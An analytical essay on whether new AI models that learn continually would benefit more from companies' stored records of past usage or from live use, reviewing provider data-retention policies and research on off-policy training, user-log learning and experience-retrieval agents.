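OpenAI later improved the system that reads these histories, so ChatGPT is also an example of rereading. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2025 version as a "step-function improvement" in how well ChatGPT personalized its answers, and reports that the 2026 version recalls relevant facts better still. The comparison is not a clean test of rereading, because users had also added another year of chats. All three of OpenAI's tests concern knowledge of the user. They check whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences, and notices when something is out of date. In one example, a user asks what to buy for an underwater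 camera, and ChatGPT recommends parts that fit the equipment the user owns. This requires remembering the equipment, but nothing in the example suggests that ChatGPT's knowledge of photography has improved.

Memory features for agents come somewhat closer to capturing skill, because the saved sessions include attempts at work. Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI records every session on the user's computer. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature that searches those records for recurring facts and procedures. The feature can draft reusable instructions for a task, which the user then approves or discards. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can also turn earlier sessions into memory files if the user turns this on, though OpenAI's *Memories* describes the result as a "helpful local recall layer".

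Anthropic's dreaming feature, which reviews agents' past sessions and rewrites their notes, can read up to 100 sessions at a time. According to Anthropic, this usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours, so a customer with months of saved work could have new notes from it the same day. The customer also chooses which Claude model reads the sessions, so someone who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 can run the feature again on the same sessions with the newer Claude Fable 5.2, provided that nobody has deleted them. A better model can already draw new lessons from old sessions, although those lessons go into notes instead of weights.

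The best result so far comes from Harvey, a company that uses Claude agents for legal work. Anthropic reports that the agents completed about six times as many tasks in Harvey's tests once they used dreaming, which means they completed at most about 17% before. Anthropic says the agents remembered ways around problems with particular file types and patterns in how particular tools behave. It seems likely that a few such obstacles had stopped the agents repeatedly, and that a note about each was enough to get them past it. This is a real gain in useful work and the kind of jump in value that Patel described. But it is weak evidence that agents can learn legal judgment in the same way, because teaching someone which argument will convince a judge takes much longer than telling them how to open a problem file.

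## What the stored records contain and who may train on them

Dreaming could help Harvey's agents only because records of their earlier sessions still existed. An AI company that wants its next model to learn from everyone's past work needs such records from many thousands of customers and their permission to train on them.

### How much work passes through the models

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company's models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month as of May, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. If a leading model trains on about 100 trillion tokens, Google's models were processing the equivalent of a whole training corpus every day.

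Some of this traffic comes from other companies' software, which reaches the models through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's APIs handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day, more than four times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion a minute for its own API in October 2025, close to Google's 7 billion at the time.

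These totals overstate how much there is to learn from. When Google announced 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in 2025, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort. An agent, for example, processes the whole session so far before each step. If a task takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, the finished record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 2.5 million tokens to produce it. Even if Google's monthly total were cut 25-fold to account for this, about 128 trillion tokens would remain, more than a training corpus every month.

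A large number of tokens can also come from very few people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that a little over 2,000 enterprises had used that many tokens on Google's models in a whole year. A learner might get less from that one person's records than from the records of a thousand bookkeepers, each a thousandth the size, since the bookkeepers would have run into many more kinds of problem.

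The backlog is also mostly recent, because use has grown so fast. Google's API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to 10, 16, 22 and then 32 billion in successive quarters. Assuming steady growth between those points, the year's traffic equals about 190 days of traffic at the latest rate. So even if Google had saved and could train on all of it, new traffic would match it in about six months, or in less than five if traffic kept growing as quickly.

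Google's own staff have also produced a large stock of records, which Google can use without asking any customer. Pichai said in May that Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. He said this use created a "powerful feedback loop" that helped improve the Gemini 3.5 model. But most of these records presumably concern software, and they were very recent. When use doubles every three weeks, all earlier use adds up to about a month at the current rate.

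### What the companies keep and may train on

The product a customer uses largely determines how much of their work a provider can train on. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. But in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises not to train on data from the API or from the business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT unless the customer explicitly opts in.

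OpenAI keeps personal ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days, according to a third-party summary, BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data?*. OpenAI could therefore have years of usable records from someone who has used ChatGPT since 2022 and never deleted a chat or opted out. Earlier models may already have trained on some of these records, but a system that learns better could train on those again.

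Anthropic's backlog from personal accounts is probably much newer. In 2025 the company began asking personal Claude users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and gave existing users until October 8 to decide. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) extended storage to five years for those who agreed. The new terms covered only new or resumed sessions, so a conversation from 2024 was excluded unless the user resumed it. By December 2026, most of the records Anthropic could use under these terms were therefore no more than about 14 months old.

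*The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts. The article was about whether Claude had really made a biological discovery on its own. Anthropic's terms allow it to train on conversations when users agree, so the statement can't mean that its policy is never to do so. Anthropic may have meant only the model involved in that discovery, or it may not yet have used the permission it has. In the second case, a year of consenting users' chats would still be unused and available for training, as the stock view requires.

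Records of API use disappear much sooner. Anthropic deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it needs them longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?* OpenAI also keeps API data for about 30 days, according to BAA Atlas. Even if every API customer gave permission for training tomorrow, the provider would start with at most about a month of ordinary traffic, and another month of live use would double it.

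Some customers leave no backlog of records because they have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their requests and replies. Providers have usually had to give up some safety monitoring to offer this, since staff can't investigate abuse without records. In September 2026 OpenAI announced Private Intelligence. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the launch event, describes it as allowing safety review without storing content. If it works well, more customers may choose zero retention.

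The records that providers can most easily use therefore come from personal accounts, and providers mostly can't train on the work that businesses pay for. Programming is a partial exception because people can use Claude Code with a personal plan, so Anthropic may train on their professional programming sessions if they agree. A bookkeeper whose employer uses Claude through the API adds nothing to the records Anthropic can train on.

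### What a saved trajectory leaves out

A trajectory shows the model's actions and replies, but it tends to end when the conversation does, and in many jobs nobody knows by then how well the work went.

Suppose an agent drafts a letter asking a supplier to make up for a late delivery. The manager pastes it into an email but cuts the second paragraph, which would have annoyed the supplier. The next morning she settles the matter by phone and gets a discount. After the draft, the trajectory contains only the word "thanks". A model trained on that trajectory as an example of good work would learn to write paragraphs like the one she cut.

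Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a user who got a perfect answer and one who gave up may both close the window. An explicit rating helps, but the stored record may still lack what the model was working from. When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. It leaves out the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless somebody copied it into the conversation. If Claude misread a spreadsheet in a connected folder, a later model might be trained on the wrong answer and the thumbs down but not the spreadsheet.

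In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe raw records of AI use as full of trial and error, with no automatic way to tell whether the model did what the user needed. But they found that later records can show this for code completion, where an assistant suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. Every new request includes the code around the cursor, so a request made five minutes later may show what the programmer finally wrote where the model had made its suggestion.

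Dong and colleagues trained a model on these final versions, using records from developers at Tencent Cloud, and the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. So records without a verdict can still be very useful if somebody also saved what happened next. In most office work, that is harder to capture. The manager's edited letter went out through her email program, and her phone call left no text. Even in programming, the final version may contain a mistake that nobody notices for three months.

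### When an old record is better than a new one

Records usually become less useful as they age, but the results of the decisions they describe are also more likely to be known. A bank that asked a model in January 2025 whether to lend to a bakery may know by December 2026 whether the bakery is keeping up its payments. If a new learner gives the same kind of advice on its first day, the bank might have to wait just as long to find out whether the advice was good.

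For slow work of this kind, the backlog could matter far more than one would expect from the daily flow. Suppose it takes 180 days to learn whether a decision was right, and a firm has saved its decisions at a steady rate for two years. On release day, it has about 550 days' worth of decisions with known results. A learner that started without a backlog would have no results from its own decisions for the first 180 days, and would need two years to collect as many as the firm had on release day.

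This works only if someone can match the decision to its result. The AI provider may have the model's advice, while the bank has the repayment records. If the provider deletes API records after 30 days, it loses its copy of the advice five months before a 180-day result comes in. Privacy measures can also break the link. Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback before using it, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Both measures make sense, but they probably make it harder to connect advice with what happened to the same customer a year later.

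A customer that saves its own copies of both could give the matched records to a learner even after the provider has deleted everything. But matching only helps with work that an AI or a person has already attempted, so it does little to answer Reed's objection that some of the necessary experience does not exist yet.

### Why companies keep their records apart

A firm with excellent records may have good reasons not to share them. Forethought argues that, for many companies, private data keeps competitors from doing the same work equally well. If a machine-parts maker lets an AI company train a shared model on ten years of production problems, its rivals can soon benefit from that experience by buying a subscription. According to Forethought, the most successful sales pitch for business AI at the moment is a promise never to train on the customer's data.

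That secrecy hinders learning most on rare problems. If each of 500 import firms runs into a certain customs dispute about once a year, a shared model could learn from about 500 examples a year, while a separate model at each firm would have only one. Even a learner as good as a person might misunderstand a rule it had seen applied only once. Secrecy matters much less for common tasks, because a single firm may process thousands of ordinary invoices in a month.

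The coding results from Tencent Cloud suggest that pooling records across companies might be useful. Dong and colleagues trained a model on data from the company's own developers, and it also worked well for outside users. It seems to have learned something about programming in general as well as the habits of one company. Records from one accounting firm might help other firms in the same way, though different companies' software probably has more in common than their office procedures do.

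One way to get companies to share their data is to pay them enough. Forethought expects that an AI trained on a company's data, perhaps together with similar companies' data, could create far more value across the economy than the company could earn by itself. If the parts maker expects $50 million in future profits, and its records would be worth $300 million to an AI company serving the whole industry, any price between the two would leave both better off. The AI company could pay in its own stock.

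But a chief executive may want to keep running the business, or may hold out for more money. Holding out is unlikely to work for everyone, since an AI company that wants dental records can choose from thousands of practices. A business whose records nobody else can match has much more bargaining power, and its refusal could leave an important gap in a shared model's training data.

This answer is weaker for the first good learner, which may arrive too early for it to apply. Forethought describes a world where AI has already automated AI research and can turn a company's records into enormous amounts of useful work. It says the gain from sharing is much smaller today, and gives this as a reason why companies don't sell. If a good learner arrives before AI reaches that stage, providers will more likely offer the discounts Patel expects than buy the secrets of whole businesses.

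### A model for one company

Forethought has more confidence in an exclusive deal, in which the AI company trains a version of its model on one customer's records and promises to use it only in that customer's work. The parts maker's rivals never get access to what the model learned, so the firm can benefit from its backlog and keep its advantage. Forethought accepts that the model would learn more slowly than one trained on many firms' records.

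Such a deal can still fail. Customers may not trust the AI company to keep its promise, and employees may resist handing over the records that would let a model replace them. The law may delay some uses of information about the firm's own customers, though Forethought doubts this will be a major obstacle. Some companies are also slow to adopt anything new. But in a competitive industry, Forethought expects the holdouts to agree, because once one company uses AI successfully, its rivals will struggle to compete without it.

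Running a separate model can also be expensive, because a chip works efficiently when it loads one set of weights and uses them to answer many requests together. Patel estimates that for a model such as DeepSeek V3, a large open model, it is best to process more than 2,400 requests at a time. A big company with thousands of employees and agents could keep a private version that busy, but one person with a private version might need more than 100 times as much computing power for each answer.

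This problem would mostly disappear if each customer needed only a small set of extra weights alongside the shared model. Patel's estimate applies when learning about one company requires changes throughout the weights. The estimate doesn't apply to notes, because thousands of customers can use notes with the same model. A small firm might therefore get its first gains from notes, while a large one could afford to train on its whole archive.

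### The same release, different jumps

The size of the jump could differ greatly between customers who get the same learner on the same day. Imagine three insurance firms that have used AI at a steady rate for three years. Firm A saved all its AI agents' work and agrees to have a private model trained on it. Firm B saved nothing, but gives permission to use the last 30 days of records, which its provider still has. Firm C has a zero-retention agreement and starts saving its work only when the learner comes out.

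| | Days of its own experience at release | After 90 days of live use | After one year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firm A | 1,095 | 1,185 | 1,460 |
| Firm B | 30 | 120 | 395 |
| Firm C | 0 | 90 | 365 |

After a year, Firm B's small backlog gives it only 8% more experience than Firm C, while Firm A still has four times as much as Firm C. If the firms' use of AI had grown rapidly instead of staying level, Firm A's lead would be smaller, since more of its records would come from recent months. If many of Firm A's old records lacked outcomes, only some of its 1,095 days would count as usable stock.

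Firm C can also benefit from records that other people have shared. Before release, a provider may have trained the common model on records from its own staff and from personal accounts. Firm C's programmers would then see an improvement on the first day, because many of those records concern software. Its claims adjusters would probably see less improvement, unless other insurers had agreed to pool their records. Either way, the model would still have to learn from scratch Firm C's own rules for handling claims.

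## How well a model learns from records of earlier work

Firm A's three years of insurance claim records all describe the work of older models. A new model would have handled some of the claims differently, and nobody knows how those claims would then have turned out.

An agent that writes to suppliers about late deliveries has the same problem on a smaller scale. In one saved record, the old model asked for a 10% discount and the supplier refused. The new model would instead ask for free shipping on the next order. The record doesn't show how the supplier would have answered that request, so the new model has to send its own letter and wait for a reply to find out.

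A model's policy is its way of choosing actions. Data is on-policy if it comes from the same version of the model that is training on it, and off-policy if it comes from an older version, another model or a person. For a new model, nearly the whole stock of earlier records is off-policy, so if models learn badly from off-policy data, the stock is worth much less than its size suggests. Live use supplies on-policy data, as long as the company trains on it before the model has changed much.

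### Learning from another model's choices

Old records can still be informative, because a model doesn't do the same thing every time. Suppose the old model wrote 100 letters. Ninety requested a discount, and 18 of those succeeded. The other 10 requested free shipping, and 6 succeeded. A new model that would make each request half the time can use these records to estimate its own success rate without sending any letters. It counts each shipping letter five times, because it would write such letters five times as often, and each discount letter about 0.56 times. This gives an estimate of 40 successes per 100 letters, compared with 24 for the old model.

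This breaks down when the new model often does something the old one hardly ever did. If only one letter in 1,000 had asked for free shipping, that letter might have to be counted 500 times, and the estimate would depend on how one supplier happened to reply. The problem is worse for long tasks because the differences multiply with each step. If a record has 50 steps and the new model is 20% less likely than the old one to take each of them, it is about 70,000 times less likely to produce the whole record.

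*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney, 2021) suggested that learning from another's choices could fail badly even when the records were complete. The experiment trained pairs of programs in tandem on Atari video games. One program chose the moves, and both learned from the same record of play by the same method. In most games, the passive program ended up far worse than its partner because it could not test its own mistakes. If it overrated a move, its partner might never make that move, so nothing in the record would correct the error.

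Data can also become stale while a model is still training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that learned a team video game by playing it. When the developers collected long stretches of play before training on them, the start of a game had been played with weights that were by then at least an hour old. Older data slowed training significantly, so the developers switched to sending data in small pieces.

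These programs started with no knowledge of their games. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, so it has fewer basic errors for live practice to correct. Its weights also need to change much less, so most old records stay close to what the updated model would do.

### How much staleness costs a language model

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the drawback directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, write several answers to each question. They then paired a good answer with a bad one and trained the model to prefer the good one. A program checked answers to math problems, and a second model scored answers to ordinary chat requests.

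The experiment varied how often the copy of the model that wrote the answers received the newly trained weights. In the fully offline version, the copy never received them, so the model trained only on answers written with its original weights. In the fully online version, the copy received new weights after every update.

| When the answering copy received new weights | Math problems solved | Chat score |
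|---|---:|---:|
| Before any training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |

The chat score is the percentage of comparisons, adjusted for length, in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The fixed set of old answers produced 56% of the gain from constant refreshing in math and 46% in chat. Refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked as well as constant refreshing in math but made training unstable in chat.

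This is good evidence that off-policy records are useful, but that relying on them alone gives worse results. The offline data was only mildly off-policy, though, because the answers came from the same model before training. A company's backlog would include answers from models two or three generations old.

The chat experiment also suggests a better way to use a backlog, which is to keep the old requests and have the model write new answers. Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They ignored ChatGPT's replies and had their own model answer instead. The best results came from on-policy training on this small stock of saved requests, which the model could go through nearly 50 times in 1,500 updates.

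A company could do the same with its own records if something can score the new answers. Patel's idea of a model learning from a better-informed copy of itself works similarly, because the student makes its own attempt and the old session only informs the teacher. But fresh attempts help only when the request contains most of the information that matters. For example, the new model can write another letter to a supplier about a delivery from last year, but it can't get the supplier to reply to it.

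### Why old attempts can ruin training

Two later experiments examined why stale data does harm. Both used GRPO, a common training method in which a model tries each problem several times. Training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. It also tracks the ratio of each token's current likelihood to its likelihood when an earlier version of the model wrote it. Once this ratio is too far from 1, usually below 0.8 or above 1.2, the method stops pushing the token's likelihood any further. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a limit lets a model reuse recent attempts a few times without drifting too far from them.

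*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested fixed delays of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 updates between storing a batch of attempts and training on it, using each attempt once. With ordinary GRPO, longer delays made the model learn more slowly and end up worse.

When they removed the limit, the model at first learned much faster from data at least 256 updates old, sometimes as fast as from fresh data, but then its performance collapsed. So the old attempts still contained useful lessons, and the limit had discarded many of them. Most of the discarded tokens were at points where the model was undecided, and it tends to learn the most from those.

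The paper's method, M2PO, discards only the most extreme tokens. This reduced the share of discarded tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%, and training stayed stable. Across six models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights, tested mostly on math, M2PO on data 256 updates old performed about as well as ordinary training on fresh data. It beat other methods on old data by up to 11.2 percentage points.

That result may not hold everywhere. When *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) compared several methods on data only 32 updates old, M2PO's accuracy peaked and then declined. The paper's own method improved steadily and scored about two points higher than the best alternative on each of two small models. Methods for learning from stale data seem to be improving, but a method that is stable in one laboratory's tests may not be stable in another's.

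Standard GRPO collects new attempts about every four updates, or 1,024 times in a run of 4,096 updates. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) collected attempts only four times and made 1,024 updates on each collection. Their version matched or beat the standard one on four of five models, and training took about a third less time on average.

They also found that the collapse comes from training on bad attempts that the model would no longer make. Training on a bad attempt makes its steps less likely. After hundreds of updates, the model might almost never take the first wrong step, but training keeps adjusting all the steps that followed it. In the supplier example, this would mean correcting the tone of the third letter in a quarrel that the new model would never have started. Tian and colleagues ignore an entire bad attempt once any step in it has become 10,000 times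 less likely. Old failures therefore probably lose their value for this kind of training sooner than old successes.

Most of an old record may still be usable. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell with every method it tested when the number of updates per batch of attempts rose from 4 to 16. But a check on individual tokens still accepted 80% to 95% of the tokens as ones the current model could have written.

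These results are encouraging for the stock view, but a major limitation is that the old records come from only a few hundred or a thousand updates earlier in the same training run. A record from January 2025 may come from a model with a different design and different pretraining. The method of Tian and colleagues also needs the probability that the old model gave to each token. A company that saved only the text could recover those probabilities by running the old model over it again, if it still has the weights, but it generally couldn't do this for records from a competitor's model.

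The tasks were also unusually convenient because a program can check the answer to a math problem at any time. Every stored attempt can therefore get a clear reward signal, which much of a company's backlog lacks.

### Turning user logs into lessons

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, tried to learn from conversations that nobody had graded. Their system, UNO, gets its reward signal from what users write after the first answer. It works like this:

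1. UNO discards every session in which the user wrote nothing after the first answer.
2. A language model turns the user's later messages into short rules. If someone complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores its effect on society, the rules are to use plain language and to explain why the research matters. Sessions that produce no rules drop out.
3. The model rewrites its first answer to follow the rules. The old and new answers form a pair, with the new one marked as better.
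4. UNO groups sessions with similar requests and similar rules.
5. For each group, the model guesses which rules would apply without seeing what the users wrote. UNO measures how far these guesses are from the real rules.
6. Where the guesses are close, UNO trains a small set of extra weights on the pairs. It keeps them only if a judge model prefers the new answers at least 53% of the time.
7. Where the guesses are far off, or the extra weights fail that test, UNO trains a critic. The critic predicts what a user would object to, and the original model revises its draft before the user sees it.

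When a new request arrives, UNO uses the weights or the critic from the most similar group. If no group is similar enough, the original model answers alone.

The guessing step deals with user complaints that surprise the model. Such a complaint may contain knowledge the model lacks, or the user may be wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that a system which improves itself cannot reliably tell which. The records it could learn the most from are therefore among the riskiest to use. A critic limits the damage because the original model still writes the final answer.

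Wang and colleagues found that the same records could make a model clearly better or much worse, depending on how it was trained. They tested two open models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on four kinds of task each. UNO improved the score in all eight cases, by between 0.8 and 6.1 points on a scale that combines several tests. Two standard training methods, used on the same pairs, made the model worse in 10 of 16 cases. The contrast was greatest when the larger model had to give short answers about long documents. It scored 46.5 before training, 32.6 after one of the standard methods and 52.6 with UNO.

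Most of these logs came from simulated users responding to answers from the same model that was later trained on them, which avoids much of the off-policy problem. In a more realistic but very small test, Wang and colleagues also trained on 1,200 real conversations between people and other models, and UNO again did better than the alternatives.

A further test split the simulated logs in two. The model learned from the first half, went back into service, and collected new feedback for the second half. Its performance rose on most tasks with each batch. It received fewer complaints than a model that collected all its feedback before learning, but the ones it received were usually more informative. A weak model thus builds up a backlog of complaints quickly, partly because it repeats the same basic mistakes.

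The best evidence from real use is Tencent Cloud's code-completion system, whose 10-point rise in accepted suggestions took five months. Dong and colleagues kept their main training runs to a curated set of 50,000 samples and repeatedly improved how they extracted, cleaned and mixed the data. So most of the gain seems to have come from learning better from a limited amount of experience, as the stock view predicts.

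But it hardly supports the idea that a large backlog was necessary. More than 10,000 programmers used the tool every day and made about 273 requests each, or some 2.7 million a day. Even if only one request in 50 produced a usable sample, a single day of live use would have produced as many samples as the whole training set. For very frequent tasks like this one, a company whose model learns well could start with no records and be delayed very little. More data did help, though. In a separate test on Python, performance was still rising as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 samples.

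Cleaning the data may also mean discarding much of it. Dong and colleagues used fewer very short completions, which the model had already mastered, and fewer edits that the model predicted very poorly, which were often large blocks of pasted code. Some of those edits presumably contained knowledge the model lacked, so this filter has the same problem as UNO.

### Rewriting failures in hindsight

A failed attempt can become a useful training example if its goal is changed to match the result. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea to train a simulated robot arm. When the arm pushed a box to the wrong place, they relabeled that place as the target, so the attempt became an example of how to push a box there.

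The same method can work with text. A report that is too technical for newspaper readers might suit engineers, so a learner could keep the report and change the request. UNO changes the answer instead of the request.

A model can rewrite a record of earlier work to correct mistakes that somebody has pointed out, but it can't learn how the new version would have turned out, because nobody has tried it. If a manager tells the agent that its letter to a supplier was too long, a model can shorten the letter and learn from the shorter version. If the supplier refused a discount, a model can rewrite the letter to ask for free shipping, but it won't know whether the supplier would have agreed.

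An agent's mistake is often hard to find, because a failure at step 15 may result from something the agent did at step 3. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read the whole trajectory, trace the failure to its cause, and write a tip for later agents. If an agent fails to complete an online purchase because the account has no payment method, and then recovers by adding one, the tip is to check the payment method first. The model also writes tips from successful runs. If an agent removed items from a shopping cart one at a time, the tip might be to use the command that empties the whole cart.

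When there is no record of whether the agent succeeded, the system infers it from the agent's own comments during the task. On AppWorld, a test in which agents work with simulated apps, the tips raised the rate of completed scenarios on new tasks by up to 14.3 percentage points. For complex tasks the gain was 28.5 points, which implies a rise from about 19% to 48%. An agent's comments are a less reliable guide in real work, where it may call a letter excellent even though the manager had to rewrite half of it.

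### Looking up past work without changing the weights

Fang and colleagues have the agent look up relevant tips before it starts a task, much as the agents at Harvey read notes from earlier sessions. The model's weights never change. Off-policy data does less harm this way, because a bad example affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it.

*Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether gains arrive as a stock or a flow. The agent used GPT-4o and worked on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of five kinds of website. A typical task is to post a question in the right section of a forum. A language model read the record of each past attempt and extracted facts about the website and short instructions for common jobs. The agent then received the most relevant facts and instructions at the start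 of a new task.

In one version, the agent had a bank of experience prepared in advance and learned nothing more while it worked. In another, it started with an empty bank and added to it after every task. In a third, it started with the prepared bank and added to it after every task.

| Type of website | No bank | Prepared in advance | Built during use | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online shop | 26.6% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 32.8% |
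| Shop administration | 28.0% | 36.8% | 36.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 22.8% | 33.3% | 37.7% | 41.2% |
| Software projects | 21.4% | 36.7% | 34.2% | 37.2% |
| Maps | 18.4% | 29.5% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| All tasks | 24.3% | 33.4% | 33.2% | 36.7% |

Overall, the prepared bank added 9.1 percentage points and the bank built during use added 8.9. Together they added 12.4 points, not the 18 they might have added if their lessons were completely different, so many of the lessons must have been the same. An agent with the prepared bank got about three-quarters of the total gain on its first day and the rest through live use.

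The comparison is not quite fair. The prepared bank came from people, who explored the websites for three hours, thought up tasks and demonstrated how to do them. Ordinary records of an agent's work would be messier, and Liu and colleagues note that trajectories from aimless exploration help much less. The agent that learned during use did its first tasks with almost no experience, and those early results count toward its average, so by the end it may have been doing better than 33.2%. The websites also never changed, which made old experience more useful than it would be on sites that do.

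Liu and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know which attempts succeeded. In a version of the test where the agent saw only text, it completed 31.4% of tasks after learning from all its attempts and 33.5% after learning only from the successful ones. This two-point difference is small compared with the overall gain, which suggests that records without known outcomes can still be quite useful when the lessons are mostly about where to click.

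An agent can also learn from records of its own successes. Vishnu Sarukkai, Zhiqiang Xie and Kayvon Fatahalian reported in 2025 that an agent improved from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, when it could see examples of its own earlier successes. Nobody had to write the examples, but the agent did receive a signal from the game showing which attempts had succeeded.

### A better reader gets more from the same bank

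Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, gave several small models a bank of full trajectories that a simple scripted program had produced in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a similar game based on school science. One model, Ministral 3 8B, completed 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks without help and 64.2% with four relevant trajectories in its context window and no change to its weights. On ScienceWorld, the best result with retrieval was 35.2%, up from 10.4%.

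Much of this jump probably came from learning the game's rules, such as which commands it accepts. A model that nearly always fails because it doesn't know such rules can improve greatly after seeing one good example. Leading models already know how to use most common software, so records of earlier work are unlikely to help them as much.

Ferraz and colleagues then trained the models to make better use of what they retrieved. They trained the models only on easier types of task and tested them on harder types they had never practiced. Given two trajectories retrieved from a bank that covered the harder tasks, the original Ministral model completed 47.5% of those tasks, a version with ordinary training on the easier tasks completed 67.2%, and a version trained with retrieved trajectories completed 88.5%. All three used the same bank, so the version that was better at learning from records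 completed nearly twice as many tasks as the original with the same records available.

The records still had to cover the right kind of work. When the untrained model could retrieve four trajectories, it completed 7% of the harder tasks if the bank covered only easier ones, and 65% if the bank covered both. This supports Reed's argument that skill at learning can't make up for missing experience.

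Records of failures could also be useful. In another ALFWorld test, Ministral failed all 61 of the harder tasks on its first attempt without retrieval. The version trained to use retrieved trajectories did much better on the second attempt, when it was given records of those failures. But on ScienceWorld, giving the model its own first attempts made its performance worse. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the ScienceWorld training examples were less varied, so the model had not learned to use a failure.

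### From small banks to millions of records

A large AI company's backlog would be larger than these test sets and also harder to search. ALFWorld has six types of task and WebArena has five websites, so a search for relevant experience usually finds something close. A real backlog might contain 10,000 sessions about customs forms, in which different countries' rules contradict each other and some are out of date. The agent would need a record for the right country and year, and a plausible but wrong one could be worse than none. Ferraz and colleagues did not test what happens as a bank fills up with mixed experience over a long period.

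Training on such a mixture also brings back the problem of forgetting. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model only on chat requests, the share of math problems it solved fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained it on both chat and math, it solved 57.3% and its chat answers also improved. Finding a good mixture is fairly easy with two kinds of task, but with thousands of occupations, a company might not notice that training on advertising work had made its model worse at tax returns.

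Wang and colleagues consider using UNO in a service with 100 million sessions a day. If 1% of those contained clear, usable feedback, the company would have a million new lessons to sort every day, almost a thousand times as many as in their test with real conversations. The other 99% of sessions would go unused. A better learner might find lessons in them, but no experiment has yet shown how much they contain.

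Records of long projects are even harder to learn from. In code completion, the final version usually appears within minutes or hours. Dong and colleagues expect that when work takes days or weeks, it will be much harder to tell which of the agent's suggestions contributed to the result. They also point out that the final code may be a quick fix that the programmer regrets. A model that learned from millions of such records might learn to write quick fixes too.

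Variety also has an advantage that these small tests can't measure. One old model may have asked every supplier for a discount, but a backlog from many models and thousands of customers probably includes some requests for free shipping. The more varied the choices in the records, the more often they include the result of the action a new model would choose. This could make a large mixed backlog much more valuable than an equally large one from a single model, if the company can match each choice to its result.

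## How fast learning from live use can go

A company with no old records might be able to gather new ones quickly. If a million copies of a model work for 24 hours, they gather about 2,700 years of experience, or about 12,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. Someone who holds the flow view could therefore accept that a new learner starts with nothing and still expect it to improve within days, in which case old records would hardly matter.

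Forethought's estimate of about 300 years of experience per job comes from multiplying 1,000 people by four months of recorded work each. AI copies could accumulate that much experience sooner because they don't sleep. Working at human speed, 1,000 copies would put in 300 working years in 25 days, and a million copies could do that in 1,000 jobs at once.

Kokotajlo's comment on Patel's December 2025 essay describes an AI learner that needs 1,000 times as much data as a person. If a person learns a job in six months, this learner would need 500 working years of experience, which 20,000 copies could supply in about two days. The copies would also seek out the data they lacked. If they kept failing at customs disputes, they could look for customers who had them rather than wait for a few to turn up among thousands of routine invoices.

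All three calculations count hours of work. A fleet can accumulate hours very quickly, but it can't make the results of the work arrive any sooner.

### What more copies cannot speed up

If 1,000 gardeners each plant a tomato seed on May 1, they all find out in August how well their methods worked. Having 1,000 results to compare is far better than having one, but they waited just as long as a single gardener would have. They also have to wait until the following spring to try anything else.

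Forethought's 300 years have the same limit, because no single recording lasts longer than four months. If the recordings run from May to August, they show 1,000 bookkeepers at work but none of them closing the books at the end of December. They also can't show whether somebody hired in July was still a good choice a year later. Forethought expects slower progress on skills specific to one role, where the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. Four months of shadowing that person gives four months of experience, however many copies of the AI watch.

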